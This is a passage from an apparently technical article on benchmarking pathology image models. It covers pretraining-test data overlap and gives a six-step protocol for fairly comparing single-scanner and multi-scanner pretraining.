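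The effect of overlap between pretraining and test data is harder to measure when the affected models differ in other ways. Midnight-12k was pretrained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of cancer data. Of the 20 pathology models, it had the seventh-highest median margin on Camelyon but the highest on a test made from TCGA slides. Grisi and colleagues found evidence that overlap contributed to this advantage, but overlap can't be the whole explanation, because other models pretrained on TCGA had no comparable one. GPFM, the only model known to have used Camelyon slides in pretraining, came 16th on the Camelyon test.

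Pretraining the same model twice, with and without the test slides, would give a cleaner measurement. This would also help with MorphEm, since most of its benchmarks share images with CHAMMI-75.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to pretrain on images from its own scanner, A, or from several makes of scanner. The numbers below are only examples.

1. **Hold out devices first.** Keep two makes of scanner out of pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of settings. Split the data by patient before cutting slides into tiles, and search the pretraining set for copies and close matches of test images.

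2. **Match data and compute.** Pretrain a narrow encoder on 900,000 tiles from scanner A, and a broad one on 300,000 tiles each from A, B and C. Use the same architecture, starting weights and objective, and let each encoder process 90 million tiles, counting repeats. Then train a third encoder on only the 300,000 tiles from A, also for 90 million. Comparing the broad encoder with the third one shows whether adding outside tiles helps, and comparing it with the narrow one shows whether outside tiles are as good as more tiles from A. Repeat the experiment at a second model size.

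3. **Tune every model equally.** Try the same number of settings, such as 20, for each encoder, for a general photograph model and for a small network trained from scratch. Choose between them using validation images from the familiar scanners. If the held-out scanners influence the choice, they are no longer a test of new devices.

4. **Adapt the encoders in more than one way.** Use both a linear probe and fine-tuning, with 100 and 10,000 labelled examples.

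5. **Use several random seeds.** For the driving study's 1.2-point gain in dense fog, measured over three seeds, the standard error is √((1.2² + 0.7²) / 3), or about 0.8 points, so the gain is only one and a half standard errors. Halving the error would take 12 seeds. If possible, repeat pretraining as well, because repeating only the fine-tuning misses some of the variation.

6. **Report every condition separately.** Give the accuracy for each scanner and task, with its spread across seeds, as well as the mean and the worst result. Scan some samples on every device and report how many the model classifies correctly on all of them, along with how accurately a classifier can identify the scanner. To separate the effect of staining, add simulated changes of known size, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) do in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in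 computational pathology*.
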